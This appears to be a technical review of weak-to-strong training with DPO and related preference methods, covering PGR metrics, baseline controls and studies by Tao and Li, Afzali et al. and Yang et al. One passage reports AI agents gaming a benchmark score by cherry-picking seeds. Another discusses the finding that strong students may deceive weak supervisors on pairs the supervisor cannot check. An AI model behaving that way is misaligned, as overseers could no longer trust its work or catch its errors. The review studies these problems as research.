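# Preference optimization in weak-to-strong training for text generation

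## Weak-to-strong training and direct preference optimization

Weak-to-strong training trains a large language model on labels produced by a smaller, less capable model. Researchers use it as a stand-in for a problem they expect to face later, when people have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check. Developers steer today's models largely with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's responses and training then favours the kind they preferred. This depends on people being able to tell a good response from a bad one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) gave the example of a million lines of intricate code, which people may not be able to judge, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the OpenAI paper that set up the experiment. They had no superhuman model to test, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a larger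 one in place of the superhuman system.

The first tests of weak-to-strong training mostly used tasks with fixed answers. Later work applied the method to text generation, often through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected. Several papers report gains, but it is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the weak model's judgement, because the same training run usually also gives the strong model more text and more optimization steps, and sometimes a share of the human labels.

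### The three-step experiment

Burns and colleagues split a correctly labeled dataset in half. They fine-tune a small pretrained model on the first half, continuing its training on this one task. This is the weak model, also called the weak supervisor or weak annotator, and the human or ground-truth labels it was trained on are the seed labels. The weak model then labels the second half, which it has not seen. Next, they fine-tune a large pretrained model, called the strong model or student, on those weak labels alone. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on ground-truth labels. This copy's score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model can do the task with sound supervision.

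A student that fitted its training labels perfectly would reproduce the weak model's mistakes and score no better. The hope is that pretraining has already given the large model good representations of the task, so that rough labels are enough to bring them out. The results partly supported this. The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, spanning seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, on 22 yes-or-no language tasks, chess puzzles and the preference data behind ChatGPT. Students beat their supervisors almost everywhere. On the language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the distance between the weak model and the ceiling. Adding a loss term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions raised the median share recovered on these tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent where the difference in model size was largest. On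 the preference data, the share recovered was roughly 10 percent and almost never passed 20 percent.

The preference setting is the closest of these to text generation. Burns and colleagues trained a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for better responses. They measured how often it picked the response that people had picked. In ordinary RLHF, a developer would then optimize a text-generating model (a policy, in reinforcement learning terms) against that number. Burns and colleagues state that they left this step out, so their study provides no evidence about what a policy writes after weak preference training. The chess task counts as generative in their terms because the student outputs a move, but each puzzle has one best move and the score is still the share of correct answers. Their list of future work includes complicated generative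 tasks and reinforcement learning against a weakly supervised reward model.

### Performance gap recovered

The percentages above are values of performance gap recovered (PGR), the field's standard score:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

A student no better than its supervisor gets 0, and a student that reaches the ceiling gets 1. The problem is the denominator, as a few hypothetical scores show.

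| Weak | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|--|--|--|--|
| 60 | 70 | 80 | 0.5 |
| 60 | 71 | 80 | 0.55 |
| 60 | 61 | 62 | 0.5 |
| 60 | 62 | 62 | 1.0 |
| 60 | 61 | 59 | −1.0 |

One point of score changes PGR by 0.05 when the ceiling is 80 and by 0.5 when it is 62. In the bottom row, the ceiling is slightly below the weak model's score, which can happen by chance when the two are close. The student in that row beats both but has a PGR of −1.

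Sampling noise makes this worse. On a test set of 1,000 items, an accuracy near 60 percent has a standard error of about 1.5 points. That error shifts PGR by less than 0.08 when the gap is 20 points, but by more than 0.75 when the gap is 2 points, not counting the error in the weak and ceiling scores. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on weak labels from several preference datasets and averaged over three random seeds. One of their students, trained with a confidence loss on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, has a PGR of 1537.5 percent. Another, trained by a different method on Anthropic's helpfulness data, has a PGR of −1315.4 percent. Values this extreme arise only when the weak model and the ceiling score nearly the same. Le and colleagues also report the raw accuracy gain over the weak model, which is much easier to interpret. On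 Anthropic's harmlessness data, the gain that tied for best among their Qwen students was 1.48 points.

A high PGR on a wide gap is better evidence, but the result may still hold only on one dataset. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al.) used a chat preference task with a 0.5-billion-parameter weak model and a 4-billion-parameter student. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents reached 0.97 after 800 cumulative hours. When the researchers tried one of the agents' better ideas in Anthropic's production training, it added half a point, which was within the noise. All of these experiments again tested classification, in which the model chooses between two given responses.

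For text generation, the ceiling is usually a strong model trained with DPO on human preference labels. Instead of accuracy, the score may be the average output of a gold reward model (a separate, usually larger reward model used as the judge) or the win rate, which is the share of comparisons a policy wins against some opponent. These two scores are not linearly related, so the same three models can have a different PGR under each. Human preference labels also contain mistakes, so a student that scores above the ceiling need not be an anomaly.

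### Why generated text is harder

In classification, each item has a label, so the weak model has a simple error rate that the student can improve on. Text generation has no equivalent, because a request for travel advice, for example, has many acceptable answers, and two good ones may have hardly a sentence in common. A weak model's answer can also be adequate but still a poor training target for a student that could have written something better.

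Language models also write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. If a model had an independent 99 percent chance of producing an acceptable token at each step, it would have about a 13 percent chance of producing 200 tokens without an error. This calculation overstates the damage because real models recover from some errors, but an early error in an argument or story tends to shape the rest.

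A more technical obstacle arises when the weak and strong models come from different families. In classification, both choose among the same labels, and the student can train on the weak model's full probabilities (soft labels) instead of only its top label. In generation, the two models may split text into different tokens, so the weak model's probabilities do not correspond to the tokens the student predicts. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) multiply the weak model's token probabilities within each word to get a probability for the word, then split it into factors for the student's tokens according to the student's own confidence. If a word has probability 0.64 and the student splits it into two tokens with equal confidence, each receives 0.8. If the student is less confident in one token, that token gets the lower value.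 The procedure assumes that weak and strong models are confident in similar places, which is plausible but would be less so if the models differed greatly in ability.

Training a student to reproduce a weak model's text also teaches it the weak model's factual errors, vocabulary and habit of stopping too soon, because every token is a training target. Burns and colleagues saw similar copying even in classification. Their students agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so they had learned some of its errors. On the reward-modelling task, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. They point out that plain imitation with unlimited data should end in a PGR of zero. However, larger students copied the supervisor's errors less than smaller ones did. It is doubtful how far this carries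 over to text, because their experiments also suggest that easily imitated errors do more harm, and a small model's writing style is probably easy to imitate.

### From imitation to preferences

Copying a text token by token is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For a prompt *x* and a target response *y*, the model π with parameters θ minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

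so that each target token becomes more probable given what precedes it. Nothing in this loss marks one response as better than another. To use comparisons, RLHF adds the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, which assumes that each response has a hidden reward *r* and that people prefer the chosen response *y_w* to the rejected response *y_l* with probability

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

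Equal rewards give a preference probability of 50 percent, a difference of 1 gives 73 percent, and a difference of 2 gives 88 percent. In the classic procedure, a developer first fits a reward model to human comparisons in this way. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to raise the policy's expected reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model from which training began.

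Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The penalized problem has a known best solution, in which the policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(*r*/β) and divides by a normalizing sum *Z*(*x*). Solving that for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_r(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big)$$

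where π_r is that best policy. The sum *Z*(*x*) runs over every possible response, and computing it is impractical. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains of the reward, β times the log ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's, is the implicit reward, written r̂:

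$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Putting it into the Bradley-Terry formula and taking the negative logarithm yields the DPO loss for one preference pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

In an example with β = 0.1, the reference model assigns log-probabilities of −42 to the chosen response and −40 to the rejected one. Training starts from the reference model, so both log ratios are initially zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. After some training, the policy's log-probabilities are −40 and −43. The log ratios are now 2 and −3, and multiplying them by β gives implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.3. The margin is 0.5, so the model's implied probability for the recorded preference is σ(0.5) = 0.62 and the loss is 0.47.

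If the policy had instead reached log-likelihoods of −44 and −47, both responses would have become less likely, with the chosen one falling by 2 and the rejected one by 7. The margin would still be 0.5 and the loss 0.47. DPO constrains the difference between the two log-likelihoods but does not constrain their absolute values, so a falling loss does not guarantee that the model has become more likely to write anything resembling the chosen text.

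The gradient of the loss shows which pairs matter most:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\, \big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

Each training step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, with a weight that grows as the model's own ordering departs from the label. In the worked example, the sigmoid weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.38 at a margin of 0.5. If the label were reversed, the same policy would have a loss of 0.97 and a weight of 0.62. Rafailov and colleagues found that the weight is needed, since a version without it could make the language model degenerate. Giving the most weight to pairs where the model disagrees with the label is sensible when the labels come from humans. When they come from a weak model,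 though, those pairs include ones that the student ordered correctly and the weak model got wrong, so DPO pushes the student hardest to adopt those errors. Variants with smoothed labels exist partly to reduce this effect.

In the original experiments, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat the human-written reference summaries about 61 percent of the time with GPT-4 as judge, compared with 57 percent for proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF. Because the preference labels came from humans, this result shows only that DPO works when the labels are reasonably good.

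### Where the weak model enters

A weak model can contribute to this procedure in three ways, each of which passes on different faults. First, it can write responses for the strong model to imitate through SFT. This is the most direct extension of weak-to-strong training from classification, and the most likely to make the strong model copy the weak model's faults.

The weak model can instead rank responses written by others. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) first train a small model with DPO on human-labelled pairs. The small model then computes the implicit reward of both responses in each unlabelled pair, and the one with the higher reward becomes the chosen response for the student's DPO training. The weak model contributes one binary choice per pair and none of the text, so the quality of the student's examples depends on whoever wrote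 the responses.

The remaining option is to score responses by likelihood. In the preference stage of Cui and colleagues' method, the student writes several responses to a prompt, and the weak models score each one by the probability they assign to it. The most probable response becomes the chosen one and the least probable the rejected one. The student therefore learns from its own writing, which is an advantage if it writes better than its supervisors. But a response that is likely under a weak model is not necessarily good. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) notes that the weak models in this scheme had no training on preference data, and replaces them with weak models trained by DPO. Raw likelihood also favours short text. At an average log-probability of −0.7 per token, a 50-token response totals −35 and a 100-token response totals −70, so the shorter one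 wins however useful the second half of the longer one is. Implicit reward subtracts the reference model's log-probability for the same text, which should remove much of this bias, though not necessarily all.

### Controls for a fair comparison

A fair control keeps data, labels, compute and evaluation the same, so that a gain can be attributed to the method. Nine such comparisons or conditions matter for preference training with weak labels.

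1. SFT alone. DPO normally starts from an SFT model, so the right starting point for measuring its gain is that model, trained on the same texts, and not the untuned base. Rafailov and colleagues included a baseline that only imitates chosen responses. On the Reddit summaries it did not improve significantly on the SFT model, which strengthens the case that DPO itself was responsible there.

2. The seed labels spent directly on the strong model. Somebody labelled the data that trained the weak model, and those labels could have trained the strong one. If that works as well, the detour through a weak model has saved nothing. The control bears most on practical claims that weak labels are a cheap substitute for people. It bears less on the analogy with superhuman systems, where the seed labels stand for whatever competence the human supervisor already has.

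3. The strong model ranking its own outputs. A large model may be able to judge responses from a prompt alone. On chess, Burns and colleagues found that students with much weaker supervisors sometimes did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning at all. Wen and colleagues ran a carefully prompted baseline of this sort. One of their agents' two representative methods leaned heavily on the student's unaided predictions, and it failed on code, where those predictions were poor.

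4. The best single weak model. Where a method combines several supervisors, an average over them is too easy an opponent. The single model needs to be the one that does best on validation data, since picking it on the test set would favour it unfairly.

5. Random or shuffled preferences. Keeping the same pairs and scrambling the labels shows how much improvement comes from exposure to the text. This can be a good deal. Tao and Li trained a student only on pairs where the weak label contradicted the human one, and its gold reward still ended well above that of the untuned model.

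6. Equal data and compute. A student that goes through SFT and then DPO has had more training than one that stopped after SFT, and methods that sample several responses per prompt pay for the extra generation too. The baseline should get the same number of examples and steps, and an equal effort at tuning its settings.

7. Repeated seeds. Fine-tuning results vary with the random seed, and a researcher who runs many seeds and keeps the best will find improvements that are not there. Wen and colleagues list repeated cherry-picking of seeds among the ways in which their agents gamed the score. Uncertainty in the evaluation comes on top of this. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) prints margins of between 0.3 and 2.8 points beside its supervised baselines on AlpacaEval2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks with a language model as judge, and differences of a point or two there mean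 little.

8. A common evaluation reference. A win rate depends on the opponent. Rafailov and colleagues compared every summarization method with the same human-written summaries, and every dialogue method with the dataset's preferred responses. A 60 percent win rate over an SFT model and a 60 percent win rate over an untuned one are different achievements, and nobody can subtract one from the other.

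9. Control for length. Judges, human or automatic, may reward a response for being longer, and a method can gain by teaching the student to write more. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 liked long, repetitive summaries more than people did when the prompt asked only which summary was better. Under that prompt DPO won 47 percent of comparisons with PPO. When they asked which summary was more concise as well, the figure for the same outputs was 54 percent, and human raters put it at 58.

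## A single small model labelling preferences in place of people

Tao and Li studied the simplest way of using a weak model in preference training, in which one small model ranks pairs of existing responses and a larger model trains on the rankings. Their weak model was OPT-125M, with 125 million parameters, and most of their students came from the same OPT family, with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. They concluded that the weak model's labels can match or beat human labels. Burns and colleagues had found that weakly trained students recovered only about a tenth of the gap on preference data. The two studies measured different things, so their results can't be compared directly, and this difference explains much of the disagreement about single weak annotators.

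### Training on the weak model's rankings

The main dataset was HH-RLHF, a collection of dialogues from Anthropic in which crowd workers marked the more helpful or harmless of two responses. After filtering by length, Tao and Li had about 100,000 training pairs. They divided these into a labelled part and a part whose human labels they set aside. They trained OPT-125M with SFT on the human-chosen responses in the labelled part, then with DPO on the same pairs. They then used it to rank the remaining pairs by implicit reward.

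The student then went through the same two stages on the newly labelled pairs. Each weak label therefore determines both which response the student imitates during SFT and which response DPO makes relatively more likely.

Tao and Li also trained students of the same size on the same pairs with the original human labels, as the strong ceiling. This compares the two sources of labels fairly, but it does not measure how much either source adds over training on the same text with useless labels.

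A gold reward model built on Mistral-7B scored the students' responses. An OPT-1.3B student scored about 2.2 before tuning, 4.63 after training on human labels and 4.84 after training on weak labels. A Mistral-7B student scored 7.19 with human labels and 7.90 with weak labels. If the weak model's own responses score below the ceiling, these results give a performance gap recovered (PGR) slightly above 1. Weak labels also beat human labels on Reddit summaries and under two other gold reward models. Even when only a sixteenth of the data had human labels, the student trained with weak labels stayed close to the one trained on human labels.

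The evidence that weak labels match human labels is stronger than the evidence that they beat them. When Tao and Li repeated the OPT-1.3B experiment with five other random divisions of the data, the student averaged 4.81 with weak labels (variance 0.12) and 4.67 with human labels (variance 0.14). Those variances imply a standard error of about 0.23 for the difference, which is larger than the difference itself. The choice of weak model matters about as much as how the data is divided. The same student scored 4.55 with labels from GPT-Neo-125M, below its result with human labels, and 4.87 with labels from Pythia-160M.

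The results were similar when Tao and Li had GPT-4 rate responses from the weak-label and human-label versions of five students. The win rates were all close to 50 percent. However, each comparison used 100 prompts, so the standard error is about 5 points, and a true win rate of 42 or 58 percent could plausibly have produced the same result. Tao and Li also instructed GPT-4 to consider the level of detail, which may favour longer responses, and did not control for length.

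Tao and Li then varied the supervisor while keeping OPT-1.3B as the student. OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B and Llama-3-8B, all trained on the human-labelled pairs, produced students of nearly equal quality. GPT-4, which worked from a prompt alone, was sometimes a worse annotator than OPT-125M. This is less surprising given that the small models had learned from the crowd workers' labels for this dataset and GPT-4 had not. The near-equal results for the three trained supervisors could mean that small models judge these pairs about as well as large ones, or that the student's final score doesn't depend much on the labels.

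### Where weak and human labels disagree

OPT-125M's labels matched the crowd workers' on 60.6 percent of pairs. To test how the disagreements affected training, Tao and Li trained OPT-1.3B separately on the pairs where the labels matched and the pairs where they differed. In an appendix, they also replaced the weak model's errors with random ones at the same rate.

| Labels used to train OPT-1.3B | Agreement with human labels | Gold reward |
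|--|--|--|
| Untuned model | – | 2.2 |
| Human labels | 100% | 4.63 |
| All weak labels | 60.6% | 4.84 |
| Weak labels, agreeing pairs only | 100% | 4.78 |
| Weak labels, disagreeing pairs only | 0% | 4.01 |
| Human labels with 39.4% reversed at random | 60.6% | 3.91 |
| Only the pairs left unreversed in that set | 100% | 4.57 |
| Only the reversed pairs in that set | 0% | 1.53 |

The student scored 4.01 after training on labels that all contradicted human ones. When Tao and Li instead reversed human labels on randomly selected pairs, the student scored 1.53, below the untuned model. This suggests that the labels do matter, since seeing the text was not enough to improve the student.

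The explanation is that the weak model mostly made mistakes on pairs whose two responses were about equally good. Where it agreed with the crowd workers, the chosen responses had an average gold reward of 5.93 and the rejected ones 3.66, a gap of 2.27. Where it disagreed, its chosen responses averaged 5.17 and its rejected ones 5.53, a gap of −0.36. GPT-4 also had trouble with the pairs where the weak model and the crowd workers disagreed. When Tao and Li asked it to judge each pair ten times, its majority answer made up 66 percent of its replies on those pairs, compared with 84 percent on the others. Random answers would average 62 percent.

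The average gap in gold reward measures label quality better here than agreement does. It is 1.52 for the human labels and 1.23 for the weak ones. Reversing 39.4 percent of the human labels at random would leave an expected gap of (0.606 − 0.394) × 1.52, or 0.32. So the weak labels keep about four fifths of the human labels' gap, while random errors at the same rate would keep about one fifth. The students' scores of 4.84 and 3.91 fit this, although Tao and Li report only one run with the random errors.

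These results do not show that the weak model is a better judge than the crowd workers. Tao and Li emphasize that the gold reward model scored the weak model's choice higher in 44.3 percent of the disagreements, but it scored the humans' choice higher in most of them. GPT-4 picked the weak model's choice 46 percent of the time. It is therefore odd that the gold reward model scored the weak-label student slightly higher. Perhaps a small model's labels are easier to learn because it applies simpler and more consistent criteria than a large group of crowd workers. It might also favour some feature, such as length, that the gold reward model overvalues. The experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities.

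### How accurate the annotators are

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, reimplemented the method as a baseline, under the name WS-DPO, for their own scheme of weighting pairs by confidence. They also measured how often different weak annotators agreed with the human labels, in percent:

| Annotator | Data | DPO only | SFT, then DPO | Scalar output |
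|--|--|--|--|--|
| OPT-125M | Harmless | 55.2 | 56.3 | 69.1 |
| OPT-125M | Helpful | 54.1 | 55.4 | 64.2 |
| OPT-125M | Both | 50.8 | 52.1 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Harmless | 56.1 | 57.1 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Helpful | 55.2 | 56.0 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Both | 51.4 | 52.6 | 63.2 |

Tao and Li trained their annotator with SFT and then DPO, on helpfulness and harmlessness data together. The closest match in the table is OPT-125M at 52.1 percent, whereas Tao and Li reported 60.6 percent. Sampling error cannot explain the gap, because Afzali and colleagues tested on nearly 50,000 pairs, which makes the standard error about 0.2 points.

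The most likely cause is the way the model's probabilities are converted into a ranking, which Afzali and colleagues describe inconsistently. Their appendix uses the implicit reward, which measures each response's probability relative to the reference model, but their main text compares the two responses' probabilities directly. This choice can reverse the ranking. Suppose the SFT model gives the better response a log-probability of −60, perhaps because it is longer, and the worse one −40, and DPO moves these to −57 and −42. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.3 and −0.2, so the better response correctly ranks higher, but by raw probability the worse response still ranks much higher.

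Small models trained with DPO often seem to remain poor at ranking preferences by raw probability. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) tracked a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model through DPO. The loss fell steadily and the reward margins grew, but by the time the model began to overfit, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the pairs that the model had initially ranked wrongly by raw probability. An annotator that compares raw probabilities would therefore stay close to its accuracy before DPO, and accuracy just above 50 percent would be unsurprising.

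Other differences may have contributed to the discrepancy. Afzali and colleagues trained for five epochs (passes through the data), while Tao and Li trained for one, and they filtered HH-RLHF down to about 71,000 training pairs. They also gave the weak model only 30 percent of the human labels, but this probably matters little, since raising the share to 50 percent for a scalar-output annotator increased its accuracy on the combined data only from 61.9 to 62.2 percent. Neither group varied the settings one at a time, so the cause is uncertain.

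The scalar-output annotators replace the language model's last layer with one that returns a single score, as in an ordinary reward model. They averaged 64.8 percent accuracy, about ten points more than the annotators trained with SFT and DPO. A small model can evidently judge these pairs better than its token probabilities indicate. Making the model larger helps much less. Among scalar-output Qwen2.5 annotators, increasing the size from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raised average accuracy from 62.5 to 65.7 percent. This small gain may explain why Tao and Li's supervisors produced such similar students, and it suggests that their weak annotator was not much weaker than the alternatives at this task.

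Afzali and colleagues then compared students trained on weak and human labels. Their metric, gold reward accuracy, is the share of test prompts on which a reward model scores the trained student's response above the SFT model's. This is useful because Tao and Li gave their gains relative to the untuned model and reported no score for SFT alone. Averaged over four student sizes, the results in percent were:

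| Data | Student family | Human labels | Weak labels (WS-DPO) |
|--|--|--|--|
| HH-RLHF | OPT | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| HH-RLHF | Qwen2.5 | 67.3 | 68.1 |
| Reddit summaries | OPT | 55.2 | 50.0 |
| Reddit summaries | Qwen2.5 | 58.1 | 58.7 |

Weak labels performed about as well as human labels in three of the four rows. For OPT on Reddit summaries, DPO with weak labels was no better than SFT. The averages also hide large differences in both directions. On HH-RLHF, OPT-1.3B scored 71.5 percent with human labels and 66.7 with weak ones, while OPT-6.7B scored 56.1 and 62.8. These results come from single runs. A weak-label student also starts from an SFT model trained on weakly chosen responses, so if Afzali and colleagues compared each student with its own starting point, the two columns use different baselines and are not directly comparable.

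### Why near-chance labels need a random-label control

It is hard to see how annotators that agree with people on 52 to 57 percent of pairs could train students as well as human labels do. The weak labels might contain much more information than their agreement rate suggests, as Tao and Li's analysis of disagreements implies. Or they might contribute little, and most of the gain might come from SFT and extra optimization. Training a student on the same pairs with random labels could show which explanation is right.

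In theory, coin-flip labels should make the DPO stage nearly useless. If each label is right with probability *p*, whatever the pair, the expected loss at a reward margin *m* is

$$-p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-m)$$

which is smallest when *m* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). For *p* = 0.5 the best margin is 0, which is where DPO starts. For *p* = 0.521 it is 0.08, and for *p* = 0.606 it is 0.43. In practice a student can memorize individual labels over several epochs and drift anyway. The SFT stage would also still work, because both responses in an HH-RLHF pair come from AI assistants, and imitating either should teach an untuned model to answer questions in a dialogue. A coin-flip run would measure all of this together. Any further gain from the weak annotator could then be credited to its judgement.

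Neither Tao and Li nor Afzali and colleagues ran a control with coin-flip labels. The closest substitute is Tao and Li's run with 39.4 percent of human labels reversed, which keeps some of the human signal. The gold reward was 1.53 with every label reversed, 3.91 at 60.6 percent agreement and 4.63 with the human labels intact. A straight line between the first two values gives about 3.5 at 50 percent agreement. Since the reward rises more steeply at the low end, the true value is probably somewhat higher, though below 3.91. The untuned model scored 2.2 and the weak-label student 4.84, so coin-flip labels might account for between half and two thirds of the gain. This estimate is rough because the run with every label reversed used fewer pairs, and Tao and Li report no repeats of either run with reversed labels.

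Better evidence that the remaining part is real comes from Afzali and colleagues, who varied the weak annotator's training data while using a Qwen2.5-7B student. When 80 percent of that data concerned harmlessness and 20 percent helpfulness, the WS-DPO student scored 59.3 percent on harmlessness and 54.8 percent on helpfulness. With the proportions reversed, it scored 52.2 and 62.4 percent. Shifts of more than seven points in opposite directions would be surprising if the labels made no difference.

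However, the annotator seems to judge well only the kind of text it trained on. In another experiment, the student wrote new responses throughout training and the weak annotator ranked them. With a Qwen2.5-3B student, gold reward accuracy was 56.3 percent on HH-RLHF and 44.1 percent on Reddit summaries. A dedicated reward model, also with about half a billion parameters, gave 85.3 and 66.9 percent. Afzali and colleagues attribute the drop to how the student's responses differed from the pairs in the annotator's training data.

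Researchers in neighbouring areas do run shuffled-label controls. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) trained models on 251,334 annotations of moral judgements and repeated the procedure with the labels permuted, so the control received the same amount of optimization. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) randomly reassigned preference weights among responses to the same prompt, ten times in each of four settings. The real weights increased the preference margin more than any of the forty reassignments did.

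Experiments on label noise in DPO often add too little noise to show how well a policy would do without any useful labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which tests a method that corrects for unreliable labels, reversed up to 30 percent of the labels in UltraFeedback, a dataset of scored chatbot responses. At 30 percent, the policy trained with this method beat one trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels in 55.1 percent of comparisons. But 70 percent of the labels were still correct, so the result doesn't show how well the policy would have done without them.

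### No consistent gain with SimPO

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) reported a less encouraging result in *Super(ficial)-Alignment*. They used a harmlessness dataset derived from HH-RLHF, with 4,000 pairs to train the weak model, 4,000 for it to label and 4,000 for testing. Their models ranged from the smallest GPT-2 to OPT-6.7B and Mistral-7B, and some further experiments used Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters. As in Tao and Li's method, the student first learned to imitate the responses the weak model had chosen, then trained on the weak model's preferences.

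Their main algorithm was simple preference optimization (SimPO), a variant of DPO without a reference model. It uses the average log-probability per token as the reward and asks for the chosen response to lead by at least a target margin γ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

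Here |*y*| is the number of tokens in a response. Yang and colleagues set β to 2 and γ to 1. If the chosen response has an average log-probability of −1.2 per token and the rejected one −1.5, the difference in reward is 0.6. This is 0.4 below the target of γ = 1, and the loss is 0.91. Averaging removes the automatic advantage that short responses have under total log-probability.

Yang and colleagues measured each model's accuracy as the share of test pairs on which it gave the human-preferred response the higher average log-probability. When the teacher was one of the two smallest GPT-2 models, the students did not reach the teacher's accuracy. Stronger teachers helped, but students still did not consistently outperform them. Mistral-7B's accuracy improved when the researchers inserted a model of intermediate size between it and the teacher. Each of these results comes from a single run.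 The SimPO stage was also short, at one epoch of 4,000 pairs in batches of 32, or 125 updates, so the students may not have changed much after SFT.

The same researchers had more success with reward models on the same dataset. The student gave each response a single score and learned from the weak model's probabilities, and in most cases it outperformed the weak model. Similarly, Afzali and colleagues found that annotator models with scalar outputs did about ten points better than those that ranked responses by likelihood. The language models appear to contain information about which response is better that is not clearly reflected in how likely they are to write each response.

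Yang and colleagues also tested DPO, with three epochs of preference training. They measured accuracy by comparing the total log-probabilities of the two responses. DPO trains the change in log-probability relative to the reference model, which this accuracy does not measure. A student could therefore learn the weak model's preferences quite well in terms of implicit reward but show little improvement in accuracy. SimPO does not have this problem because its training objective and accuracy both use the average log-probability.

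They mainly wanted to know where the students made mistakes. They trained one student on weak harmlessness labels alone and another with a conflicting goal added, for example 4,000 human-labelled pairs that rewarded helpfulness. They then collected the test pairs that only the first student ranked correctly. Their "deception score" is the share of those pairs on which a strong model trained on true labels gives the correct answer a probability of at least 0.75 and the weak teacher does not. A high score means that most of the errors caused by the added goal were on pairs that the strong model could have ranked correctly and where the teacher could not have detected the error.

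In the reward-model experiments, the scores were mostly around or above 0.2, and some exceeded 0.5 when the teacher was the smallest GPT-2. They rose as the gap in ability widened, and the same happened with SimPO and DPO. Some of this rise is expected, because a stronger student knows more that the teacher does not. But with GPT-2-XL as the teacher, Yang and colleagues found that the score grew faster than the proportion of pairs known only to the student. They suggest that stronger models may roughly perceive what their teachers do not know and become more inclined to deceive them.

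Deception is not needed to explain the evidence. On pairs beyond the teacher's ability, its labels give the student little guidance, so the student may rank the responses correctly by only a small margin. Any conflicting training could then reverse the order. Yang and colleagues' example fits this account. For a prompt about stealing electricity, the teacher gave the harmless response a probability of 0.43, and the strong model trained on true labels gave it 0.99. The student trained on weak labels gave it 0.53, which is barely correct, and the helpfulness data lowered this to 0.30. Whatever the cause, it is still a safety problem if errors collect where the supervisor cannot detect them.

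### Generated text and accuracy on pairs

Tao and Li scored responses that the students wrote, while Yang and colleagues scored how the students ranked responses written by others. This probably explains much of the difference between their conclusions. SFT can make an untuned model's responses much better without improving how well it compares two given responses, in which case the gold reward rises a great deal and accuracy hardly changes. DPO can also improve the responses a model writes without changing most of its raw rankings.

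The baselines differ too. Tao and Li compared their students with students trained on human labels, and Yang and colleagues compared theirs with the weak teacher. A larger model usually writes better than a 125-million-parameter one even if it learns nothing from the labels, so outperforming the teacher is much easier in generated text than in judging pairs. Matching the students trained on human labels is also easy if the result depends only weakly on the labels. Tao and Li present their findings as a challenge to those of Burns and colleagues, but both can be right, because a student may write responses as good as those of a student trained on human labels and still predict human choices much less accurately.

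Tao and Li question accuracy as a measure because human preferences are noisy. GPT-4's inconsistency on the disputed pairs supports their concern. A departure from an arbitrary human choice counts as an error under accuracy but not under the gold reward. However, the gold reward has its own biases, and a high score does not show that the student learned what the labels were meant to teach. Yang and colleagues did not score generated responses, and Tao and Li did not report their students' accuracy on held-out pairs, so neither study shows how the two measures compare for the same student.

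## An ensemble of weak models with Bayesian weighting

Each student so far learned from one weak model, and nothing in the labels could correct a mistake that this model made consistently. Several weak models may make different mistakes, so a student that learns from all of them could follow the majority. Cui and colleagues (ICLR 2025) call this WeakS-to-Strong training, with the capital S marking the plural. They also treat the ensemble as a stand-in for people with different opinions. They compared three ways of combining weak models and got the best results from one they call Bayesian, in which the student predicts both the label probabilities and how certain it is about them.

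The Bayesian student clearly outperformed all its supervisors. But a plain weighted sum of losses did almost as well, so most of the improvement probably comes from something the two methods share.

### The slot-filling task

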